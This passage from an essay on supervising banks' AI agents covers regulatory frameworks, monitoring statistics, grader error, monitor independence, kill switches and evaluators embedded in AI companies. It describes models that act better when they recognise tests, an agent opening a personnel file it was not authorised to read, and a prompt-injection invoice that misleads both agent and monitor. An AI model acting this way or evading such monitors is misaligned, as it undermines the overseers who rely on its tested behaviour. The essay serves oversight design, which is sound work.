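|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | SR 26-2 | In effect since April 2026 | No |
| OCC | Bulletin 2026-54 | Issued November 2026 | Yes, mainly |
| US state supervisors | AI supervisory framework | Issued September 2026 | Yes |
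| Canada's bank supervisor | Guideline E-23 | Takes effect May 2027 | Yes, as a kind of model |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Not by name, but its definition of a model is broad enough |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | Proposed November 2025 | Yes, including agents |

Canada's supervisor includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model, so a bank will have to inventory, rate and review a chatbot much as it does a credit score. The British definition, in SS1/23, covers written inputs and outputs, which suits language models, but SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Singapore's authority proposed that firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The OCC's approach is similar but does not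 count complexity.

The American states' framework, from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that it includes generative systems, which the federal guidance leaves out. It could reach many institutions, since state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The states have published the questions examiners may ask, the documents they may request and the risk tiers they may use, so a small bank can at least prepare.

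These documents differ more in scope than in method. All rely on some mixture of inventories, risk ratings, testing and monitoring, which banks developed for simpler models. Whether those methods work for an AI agent depends on five assumptions.

### Does the model stay the same between reviews?

A validator who approves a credit score in January expects the bank to be using the same formula in June. Two Sigma's open database and Equifax's test code showed that banks could never take this for granted, but at least a change meant that something had gone wrong. With a rented language model, change is normal. The vendor may update it several times a year, and the same question can produce different answers on two runs because word selection is usually partly random.

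Random variation makes daily test cases harder to interpret. Suppose an agent handles a certain kind of request correctly 95% of the time, and an update lowers this to 90%, doubling its errors. If the bank runs 100 test requests and raises an alarm at ten or more errors, it has a 55% chance of detecting the change. With 500 requests and an alarm at 36 or more errors, the chance rises to about 99%, and an unchanged agent would trigger a false alarm in about one test in 50. Random variation is therefore manageable if software can mark the answers, because running 500 requests then costs little.

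Changes around the model are harder to deal with. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the documents it reads and the tools it can use. If a bank can switch ten tools on or off separately, there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody will validate them all. A customer-service agent that was harmless when it could only look up balances poses a different risk once it can also issue refunds, even though the model is the same.

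Yearly reviews suit such a system badly. The bank can instead repeat its tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change, and stay on a fixed model version where the vendor allows it. The OCC suggests something similar. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may write down what the agent is for, which data and systems it can use, what actions it may take and when a person should review or suspend it. Software can then compare the agent's actual permissions with that document every night.

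### Can anyone score the outcome?

A loan has a clear outcome, even if the lender has to wait for it, but when a language model answers a customer's complaint, there may be no single correct reply. Banks can have people grade a sample of replies or, more cheaply, use another model as the grader. But graders make mistakes, and those mistakes can hide a change in the quality of the replies.

Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7% of all replies. If the harmful share doubles to 4%, the grader will flag 8.4%. The problem has doubled, but the figure on the manager's screen has risen by only a quarter. The bank can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates:

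harmful share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With 8.4% flagged, this gives (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 4%. But if an update to the grader raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 7% and nobody notices, the estimated harmful share will rise from 2% to 4.3% even though the replies haven't changed. So people need to keep checking the grader against a sample of their own judgements.

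An AI agent's actions are often easier to score than the text it writes. If an agent moves money between accounts, staff can compare the amount and destination in the ledger with the customer's request. In this respect, a payment agent may be easier to monitor than a model that detects money laundering, because a bank may never discover the cases that the detection model misses.

An agent can reach a correct result by an unacceptable method. For example, it might reconcile two accounts correctly but open a personnel file it was not authorized to read. The bank therefore has to check the agent's steps as well as its results. Mistakes also become more likely as tasks get longer. If an agent takes 40 steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it will complete only 67% of its tasks (0.99^40) without a mistake, far fewer than a validator who tested only single steps would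 expect.

### Does harm show up in averages?

The population stability index, the AUC and most other bank measures summarise large numbers of cases. They can show that a model has become slightly worse for many customers, but not that it does something disastrous once in a million cases. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests in its framework that monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

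How many cases does a bank have to check before it can call an event rare? Suppose staff review n randomly chosen cases and find no incident. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still consistent with it, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean review of 300 cases shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, the bank needs three million clean cases. At two minutes each, reading them would take 100,000 hours, or about 55 people working for a year.

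The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every incident in the cases they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n, and the bank needs six million cases instead of three million. Even if they recognise every incident, finding one raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so after three million cases the bank could claim only that the rate was below about 1.6 in a million.

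Updates make this worse. If a vendor changes its model every month and the bank reviews 100,000 cases between updates, the bank can at best show that the current version's failure rate is below three in 100,000. It can combine results from several months only by assuming that the updates did not affect the rare failure, and that assumption is often what it wants to test.

Banks can concentrate their reviews where harm is most likely, such as large payments to new recipients, and use software to pick out suspicious cases from the rest. Anthropic searched its transcripts this way. The method is efficient, but the bank then has to know how many incidents the software misses, and the rule of three again limits what a random sample of the discarded cases can show.

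Limiting the damage from failures is often easier than proving that they are rare. Suppose an agent makes two million payments a month, and staff review 10,000 at random and find none wrong. The true error rate could still be three in 10,000, or 600 wrong payments a month. If the agent can send up to $1 million at a time, those payments could cost the bank as much as $600 million. A hard limit of $500 per payment would reduce that maximum to $300,000 without any further review. This supports the OCC's emphasis on consequences. Such limits work less well for harm with no natural upper limit, such as a leak of customers' medical details.

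### Is the monitor independent?

JPMorgan's reviewers gave way to pressure from the traders even though they worked in a separate department. An AI monitor has no bonus at stake, but it can share the faults of the agent it checks, especially if both use the same underlying model. It may then approve a mistaken transfer because it makes the same error as the agent.

A bank can measure how often two monitors miss the same harmful actions by planting 200 such actions in a test system and having both monitors look for them. If each monitor misses 20, and their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same action only about twice (200 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 1% of the time. If they both miss the same 15, the second monitor has caught only five of the 20 that the first missed, and together they miss 7.5%. The bank would then probably do better with a second monitor from another developer, or with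 a few simple rules.

Some attacks can defeat both the agent and its monitor. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an invoice with a line telling the agent to change the bank details. If the monitor reads the same invoice, that line may mislead it too. A rule that checks only the amount and the destination account doesn't use the invoice text, so the hidden line can't affect it.

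The monitor's evidence also has to come from a source other than the agent. An agent's summary of its own work has the same weakness as a trader's valuation of his own positions, because both come from the party being monitored. The bank's payment system can record every action the agent takes, and staff can reconcile that record with the monitor's log to see whether the monitor missed any.

Human oversight is another option, and the OCC distinguishes two forms. A person "in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If an agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the work takes almost 17 hours a day and needs two or three full-time reviewers. Because most of the payments will be correct, reviewers may start approving them out of habit, as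 Citigroup's traders did with pop-ups. To test for this, the bank could plant a few wrong payments among the real proposals, block them from going out, and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Does the model behave differently when watched?

A credit-scoring model calculates the same result whether or not an examiner is present. Some AI models can detect signs that they are being tested, and may behave better during tests than in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

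Planted test cases, which worked best against the coverage gaps at banks, are less informative when an agent recognises them as tests and behaves better for that reason. If an agent handles 1,000 planted cases without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. But if it recognised 800 of them and behaved better as a result, only the other 200 provide evidence about its real work, and the bound rises to 1.5%. If it recognised all of them, the test provides almost no evidence about its behaviour when unwatched. The bank usually doesn't know how many cases the agent recognised.

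More realistic tests help. A bank can build them from old customer requests, keeping the original spelling mistakes and odd formatting, and mix them with live work in a copy of its systems. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with a sample of its real actions. If the agent asks permission for 90% of large transfers in tests but only 60% in live work, the test results are a poor guide to its live behaviour.

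Banks have long experience monitoring employees who know they are being watched. They do not let the same person set up and approve a large payment, and American supervisors have long encouraged them to make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off, so that a colleague covering the work might discover a fraud. A bank could similarly give an agent's work to a different model for two weeks and compare the results. These controls may suit agents better than model validation does, because they depend less on a worker being honest than validation depends on a model behaving consistently.

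### Do examiners already have a template?

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure banks' AI systems operate safely, and he thinks they can start with those. Harker is a professor at the Wharton School and was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*).

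The bank cases give this view considerable support. A coverage count works the same way for payments and transcripts. An escalation rule with an owner and a deadline doesn't depend on how the model works, and neither does a hard limit on payment size. Examiners also know how to ask who can stop a system and whether that person has ever practised doing so.

The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2026) objects to a narrower part of the template, arguing that the 2011 guidance implicitly assumed models with a bounded scope, stable parameters and decisions that people could reconstruct afterwards. Agents fit all of these assumptions poorly. Reconstructing decisions is a particular problem for a lender that has to explain a refusal. It can recalculate a credit score of 620 exactly, but if it reruns an agent on the same application, the agent may take different steps and reach a different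 decision. The lender can save every input and action, and rerun the case 100 times to see how often the refusal recurs. That would show how consistent the agent is, but not necessarily why it refused this applicant.

Banks' guidance has never relied only on validation at a single point in time, which is inadequate for a system that changes every month. The 2011 text called for continuing monitoring, and SR 26-2 does too. At Starling, the software was far simpler than an AI agent, yet a wrong setting lasted more than five years because nobody tested it. The critics are right about this weakness in agents, but it was also present in how banks supervised much simpler systems.

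More continuous checking is therefore an obvious proposal, and real-time observation is one of the OCC's suggestions. How often the bank needs to check depends on how many mistakes it can tolerate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and develops a fault that makes one in 1,000 of them wrong. If testing always finds the fault, a yearly test will find it after about six months on average, when the agent has made about 1,800 mistakes. A daily test will find it after about five mistakes on average. Only a check before each action can prevent the first mistake, and the bank needs that only if a single mistake would be unacceptable.

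The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) raises a different objection, that it is dangerous for supervisors to believe AI is "close enough" to a model, to software or to a service from another firm to fit the existing rules. For example, a bank's validators might check a rented agent's answers while its security staff check passwords and its purchasing department checks the contract. Even if each group did its job well, it could be that nobody checks whether the agent might use a valid password to do something the customer never requested. The Centre recommends a more iterative approach, in which supervisors adapt as the technology and its uses change.

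The OCC accepts part of this argument. It plans to regularly update its framework, which covers 16 areas, from privacy to vendor risk. But it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. That is sensible for reporting losses, since a payment to the wrong person is the same loss whether an employee or an AI agent made it. The instruction also makes it more important for each agent to have a single owner, because otherwise the agent's risk can be spread across several departments' reports and look small in each.

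An emergency shutdown, or kill switch, is among the most concrete proposals. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests that most banks are unprepared. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told the publication that banks also need a rehearsed plan covering who can stop a model, what triggers the decision, what replaces the model and who informs the regulator and customers. Another expert in the article worried more about a drifting model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, which a kill switch can't stop until someone notices the problem.

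There is little public evidence about how well any of these controls work in banks, but a rehearsal would provide some. A bank could put a false payment instruction into a test copy of its systems and record how long the monitor takes to flag it, the responsible person takes to order a stop, and the agent takes to halt. It should also check for tasks the agent left unfinished, because a shutdown creates a new error if it happens after the agent has taken money from one account but before it has paid that money into another.

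### Could examiners work inside AI companies?

A bank can test the agent it rents, but only the developer can inspect the model's training or its activity inside the developer's company. American lawmakers have begun to consider giving the government that access. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

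Evaluators with access to a developer's systems could run several of the checks that worked at banks, or that would have worked if banks had run them. They could compare the number of agent sessions the company recorded with the number its monitor examined, and check that a supposedly sealed test environment has no internet access. They could also read the training flags that staff dismissed, which customers never see.

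An evaluator at an AI company would need more than access, since the OCC had access at JPMorgan and still missed the London Whale. The evaluator would also need a list of reports due on fixed dates, the right to take raw records without the company selecting them, and a duty to follow up on breached limits. Each repair would need a deadline and a default action if it is late, such as pausing the system.

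Evaluators would also need a standard to measure the company against. A bank examiner can put a VaR model in the red zone if it has ten exceptions in a year. AI developers have no agreed equivalent for the share of harmful actions a monitor may miss. Without one, an evaluator and a company could argue for months about whether a 5% miss rate is too high. A regulator could begin with simpler, checkable standards, such as monitoring every internal agent that can reach sensitive systems, and add numerical ones as evidence grows.

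Governments might struggle to hire people who understand these systems, since AI companies can pay them far more. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to see its problems as the company does. Rotating them between companies would help and let them compare practices. But closely supervising five or six leading developers would take far fewer teams than supervising thousands of banks.

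Developers could reasonably worry about security, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. To limit that risk, evaluators could do most of their work on the company's own machines and take away only their notes. Deciding how much to keep secret is harder, as it is in bank supervision. An AI regulator could keep technical details private and still publish how many serious findings it had made at each company and how long they had been unresolved.

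Bank supervision is also changing while others consider copying it. Under the tests that took effect in November 2026, examiners may issue only an observation to a bank whose AI agent is poorly monitored but has not yet done harm. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies of this kind, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. If an agent can make thousands of payments an hour, an examiner who has to wait until a material loss is likely may have very little time left to act.
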